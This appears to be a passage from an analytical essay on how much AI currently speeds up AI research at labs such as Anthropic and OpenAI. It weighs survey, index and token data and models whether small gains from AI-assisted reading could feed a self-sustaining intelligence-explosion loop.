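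METR suspects that employees in Anthropic's surveys answer by thinking about how long their current tasks would take without AI, including tasks they took on only because AI made them quick. Anthropic's poll asked about projects people would have worked on anyway, which should reduce the problem, but respondents may not have made the distinction carefully. If they were reporting speed, and speed exceeds value by as much as it does in METR's survey, an answer of 4 corresponds to an uplift between 1.9 and 2.7. That is close to Kwa's estimate, though still based on people's impressions.

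Anthropic's earlier surveys were much smaller, with fewer than 20 people each for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. In an outside review, METR agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the survey's size, the framing of its questions and the lack of detailed answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which makes a noticeable difference in such a small group.

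METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. This matters especially for help with reading and ideas, because employees could truthfully say that a model can't replace a researcher even if it helps them every day.

METR recommends asking managers or productivity specialists about the value employees produce. Managers may well be better judges of finished work, but they would find it hard to notice time saved on reading because they rarely see employees read.

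### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, instead measures how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI. Its R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale. In August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of the work (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 ("collaborates") or higher, and none was fully autonomous.

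IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how employees carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model chose the rating.

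The index covers much more than code, but using Claude to rate its own involvement is an obvious weakness. It would help to have people check a random sample of the ratings. The sources may also miss private thinking, since a researcher who reads a paper on the train leaves no message about it. The rise from 1% to 26% doesn't mean Claude became 26 times as useful, because if many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all to level 4.

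Mint and IT之家 report totals for all R&D work, without separate figures for engineering and thinking. If thinking makes up 30% of the work, a total of 26% could mean that Claude leads 37% of the engineering and none of the thinking, or 26% of each.

The 90% figure is more useful here. Less than 10% of the work is below "collaborates" (level 3), so if thinking makes up 30% of the work, at least two thirds of that thinking must be at level 3 or higher. If thinking makes up only 15%, at least a third must be. If the ratings are right, Claude already does large parts of the work in a good deal of Anthropic's research thinking, under close direction. But this doesn't mean researchers think faster or choose better experiments as a result.

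### What OpenAI's agents spend their output on

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for the company's research organisation, which includes managers and infrastructure staff. By mid-August 2026, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked less than people did. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. These figures show how heavily researchers rely on agents, but an agent that runs all night and produces nothing useful raises both the hours worked and the dollar amount.

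OpenAI also sorted its coding agents' output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes, into Epoch AI's six kinds of work. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total.

This is the closest any of these companies' figures come to separating thinking from coding, but tokens are a poor measure of thinking. An agent may write thousands of lines of code to carry out a decision that takes one sentence to state. Counting only output also leaves out most reading, such as the two hundred papers an agent might read to write a one-page summary. OpenAI's figures also cover coding agents, so they could exclude a researcher's discussions of her ideas with an ordinary chatbot. Planning may therefore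 get more help from AI than the figures suggest, though OpenAI says that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The company warns that its available compute has also grown a lot, so AI may explain only part of the increase. The agents still need help with longer tasks. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

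Another of OpenAI's figures suggests that its researchers, like Anthropic's, aren't short of ideas. On 7 August, the company restricted experiments with Astra, its most advanced model, for security reasons. The chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Researchers evidently had other experiments they could run at short notice, though these may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced.

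### How much of the uplift comes from reading and ideas?

None of these companies' figures or METR's published results isolates the uplift from using AI to read or form ideas. METR may already have relevant data. It asked the 349 people in its survey how they divide their working time between activities and how much they use AI for each, but says it hasn't had the capacity to analyse everything it collected. The answers might show whether people who use AI heavily for reading report larger gains than people who use it mainly for code. They wouldn't show that using AI for reading caused the difference, since enthusiasts probably use AI for everything.

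For now, the only way to estimate the contribution of non-coding help is to divide the total uplift by the uplift from coding. For Anthropic in early 2026, the discounted survey answer gives a total uplift between 1.9 and 2.7, and the code count gives 2.4 for coding alone, which leaves a factor between 0.8 and 1.1 for everything else. The lower figure more likely means that the code count overstates the uplift from coding than that AI made the rest of the job harder. If the uplift from coding were only 1.9, the factor for everything else would be between 1.0 and 1.4.

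In the earlier calculation with σ at 0.5, a tool that makes reading three times faster would add about 16% to a researcher's output once coding is fast. Anthropic could easily have a gain of that size already without it showing in any of these figures.

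## Can a small early speed-up build on itself?

When coding is slow, the reading tool makes algorithmic progress about 5% faster. A gain that small could still matter if it fed back into research. Better algorithms produce better models, which may help researchers find the next algorithms sooner. Other technologies have loops like this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* mentions computer chips, which power the tools engineers use to design better chips.

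A speed-up can fade because improvements get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. So a speed-up builds on itself only if the extra help from better models outweighs the extra difficulty of finding the next improvement.

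### Three numbers

Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI progress would show self-sustaining acceleration, which means that it keeps getting faster without growth in outside inputs such as staff or compute. Their condition is

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Research effort here combines human researchers, AI that does research, and experiment compute. The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when effort rises by 1%, allowing for improvements getting harder to find. If progress has been steady, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. The paper uses estimates that efficiency, staff and chips each roughly triple every year, which gives a return of 1.

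The last term is about 6.5 if capability is the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points and a tripling adds about 7. This figure comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, and it assumes that better algorithms raise capability the same way more compute does. That assumption may be wrong, because some algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones.

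The middle term is how much research effort rises for each extra ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculate how large it would have to be to meet the condition. If the other two terms are 1 and 6.5, it would have to be 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

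At the 15% threshold, each efficiency gain leads to another of the same size. If a new method raises algorithmic efficiency by 1%, the next model scores 0.065 points higher, which at 15% per point adds about 1% to research effort. With a return of 1, that effort eventually produces another 1% of efficiency. If the response were half as large, the first 1% would lead to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the total would never pass 2%.

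### How close is the loop to the threshold?

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineering wasn't clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16). At that rate, each 1% gain in efficiency leads to another 0.56%, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself.

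According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and research effort should rise by less than staff productivity because labour is only one of the inputs. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, the fourfold gain becomes about 2.1 times the research effort, or 5% per point. Using Kwa's lower estimate of researcher uplift, about 2.5, gives 3% per point. The calculation also mixes two models, since the survey was about Mythos Preview but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

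The threshold depends on how fast algorithms are improving, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect differ. In one, for training large models, efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, which would raise the threshold to about 18%. In another, which covers the whole process of making a model, efficiency grows tenfold a year. The return to research would then be about 2.1 and the threshold only 7%. The staff's answers, taken at face value, would exceed that threshold, but the discounted figures would not.

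Research effort may also be growing faster than it used to. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If algorithms didn't improve faster to match, the return to research would be lower and the threshold higher.

The biggest reason for caution is that 9% is an average over a period in which AI's usefulness probably rose steeply. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing, and note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points raised output by only 20%, and the last 8 brought it to four times its starting level. The recent response would then be 15% per point, right at the threshold, before any discount for overestimation or for labour being only one input. No published figures rule this out.

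Two of the paper's authors say in a note for METR that the calibration is "very loose" and meant as a first draft. They list several bottlenecks that could stop an acceleration but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. So the calibration is weak evidence that the loop was below the threshold on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, and even weaker evidence about where the loop will be in 2027.

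### What the reading tool adds to the loop

Suppose AI help with reading went from adding nothing to adding 5% to research effort over the same 16 ECI points. That is 0.3% per point, about a fiftieth of what the condition requires. If efficiency rises by 1%, reading help improves only enough to add another 0.02%. Once coding is fast, reading help adds about 8% instead of 5%, which is still only 0.5% per point.

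The contributions from different kinds of help add up, so a small one could in principle push the total past the threshold between growth that eventually slows and growth that eventually accelerates. But near the threshold, the two look almost the same for a long time. If the loop's strength rose from exactly 1 to 1.02 and outside inputs stayed fixed, progress would be at most about 5% faster by the time algorithmic efficiency had risen tenfold.

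Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models full automation, with cognitive labour in AI research rising in proportion to the quality of the software. If experiment compute didn't matter, the last two terms of the condition would multiply to 1, and the outcome would depend only on the return to research. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months and concludes that this is probably faster than research effort is growing, which would put the return above 1. The same return gives almost no acceleration when AI only helps people read.

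### A lead of sixteen days

Even without self-sustaining acceleration, a laboratory with the tool gets ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Its extra speed fades, though, because it uses up the easier improvements sooner. A laboratory that starts out 5% faster therefore gains less than the roughly 18 days a year it would gain if the speed-up lasted.

With a return to research of 1, a permanent 5% rise in effort eventually makes algorithmic efficiency 5% higher than it would have been. If efficiency triples every year, it normally takes about 16 days to rise by 5%:

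lead = 365 × ln(1.05) / ln(3) ≈ 16 days

The table compares this with a speed-up that never fades. Its figures are illustrative calculations from the assumed values, not results from Cunningham and colleagues. The calculations also assume that doubling research effort immediately doubles the speed.

| Time since the tool arrived | Lead from a permanent 5% rise in effort | Lead if progress stayed 5% faster |
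|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 days | 9 days |
| 1 year | 11 days | 18 days |
| 2 years | 14 days | 36 days |
| 5 years | 16 days | 91 days |

Another way to see the limit is that the laboratory's staff and chips are tripling every year anyway, so its research effort grows by 5% every 16 days. The tool gives it the effort it would have had 16 days later. (The earlier comparison with five weeks of compute growth counted only new chips, not new staff.)

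For the same reason, feedback from other AI help doesn't lengthen the lead as long as the loop stays below the threshold. The feedback increases the progress made each day, but the laboratory still follows the same path 16 days early.

The lead would be longer if staff and chips grew more slowly. If they grew by only 50% a year, and algorithmic efficiency slowed to match, the same tool would give a lead of about 44 days. A shortage of power or money for new chips would therefore lengthen the lead from a small research aid, but each day of that lead would represent less progress.

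A faster tool can't extend the lead by much. At σ = 0.5, instant reading makes progress about 12% faster, which would give a lead of 38 days. If AI did all research cognition instantly, but no better than people do, the lead would be between two and six months, depending on whether this work takes 15% or 40% of researchers' time.

### When AI improves only one part

A loop can also start strongly and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. In their example, a model's training requires two processes, and AI helps improve only one of them. The compute costs add up:

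1 / overall efficiency = 1 / efficiency of process 1 + 1 / efficiency of process 2

Suppose each process starts with half of the compute. If AI makes the second one 10 times more efficient, training needs 55% of the original compute, so overall efficiency is 1.8 times as high. If AI makes it 100 times more efficient, overall efficiency rises only to 1.98 times the original. Nearly all of the compute then goes to the process that AI hasn't improved, so further progress on the other one barely raises overall efficiency.

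A spurt can also end because one part has little room to improve. If the code that runs a model's calculations already gets half of the chips' possible performance, it can get at most twice as fast.

These examples are about algorithms, but the stages of research can limit one another in the same way. As reading and forming ideas get faster, they take up less of researchers' time, so speeding them up further feeds back less into AI progress unless AI is also improving the rest of the job.

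Tadepalli models this by separating AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, how much research it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Simpler models treat research labour as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, if only efficiency improves, AI eventually has to wait for people to do the tasks it can't. If only capability improves, AI has to spread the same compute over more work.

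If AI labour is unlimited on the tasks that AI can do, output in Tadepalli's model has a ceiling of the same form as in the formula for a researcher's week, but with σ at 0.61. A laboratory where AI did only the research cognition, and all of it, could produce at most 1.5 to 3.7 times what people produce alone. If AI did everything except research cognition, the maximum would be about 10 to 130 times. Both ranges assume that cognition makes up 15% to 40% of the work, and neither includes the limit from experiment compute. Automating cognition first would therefore give a short spurt, and a much larger spurt from automating other work could end because cognition had not been automated.

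Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort brings 1.07 doublings of AI's efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The figure for capability is 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Acceleration is self-sustaining only if both figures are above 1, which happens in 49% of his simulations. That share isn't an overall probability, because the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. The capability figure comes from METR's time horizons, which use tasks with measured human completion times. Decisions about what to study are hard to turn into such tasks, so the figure may overstate how fast AI is taking them over.

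Some direct evidence suggests that AI runs out of easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but stopped making much progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so the exact point where they levelled off isn't reliable.

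Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to test, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model architectures, which take more. If they are right, better judgement could be most useful after agents have found the easy improvements, because choosing tests well saves more when each one takes more resources.

### How early help could matter more

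The lead times so far assume that the tool saves time but does not improve decisions. If better decisions raised the laboratory's successes from 10 to 12 a month, research would be 20% more productive, and the eventual lead would be about two months instead of 16 days. A 10% gain, the cautious estimate for a system trained on past experiments, would give a lead of about a month.

The help may also improve with each new model. A tool that added another 5% to research effort every year would extend the lead by about 16 days a year, almost as much as a speed-up that never fades. Faster reading can't sustain such growth for long, because even instant reading would give only a limited gain. Better selection has more room to improve. If it raised research productivity by 30% over the next 16 ECI points, it would add about 1.6% per point, roughly a tenth of what the condition requires.

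It isn't clear that judgement will improve that steadily. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with improving algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. They consider an acceleration in narrow capabilities more likely in the near term, particularly on work that is easy to check, and suggest that "taste" and "vision" might lag behind. A strong feedback loop through coding could then make models much better at coding but only slightly better at advising researchers. Anthropic's test of next steps in research sessions shows improvement between model generations, but mostly at moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

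A company can also sell a useful reading tool and spend the income on chips, which speed up research whether or not its own staff use the tool. About 11% more experiment compute would speed up research as much as using the tool would. If the tool has many customers outside AI research, the income could therefore easily matter more than the time the tool saves the company's researchers.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. In the economic loop, automation raises output, and some of the extra output funds more research. In the technological loop, progress in one research sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better AI software might help engineers design better chips, which can run more AI. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing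 returns.

In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The result depends on complete automation of software research, so it gives little support to the idea that partial help could set off the same process.

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, which summarises the model, says that automating 13% of tasks in every sector of the economy would be enough for explosive growth. That threshold sounds much easier to reach, but it isn't comparable to the perhaps 10% of an AI researcher's time that goes on reading. The 13% also applies to sectors that make chips and ordinary goods, and it counts tasks that AI has taken over, not tasks that it helps people do faster.

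The economic loop may also be slow or weak. New data centres take time to build, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue. A modest rise in sales might therefore hardly change a company's research budget, unless it also led investors to provide more.
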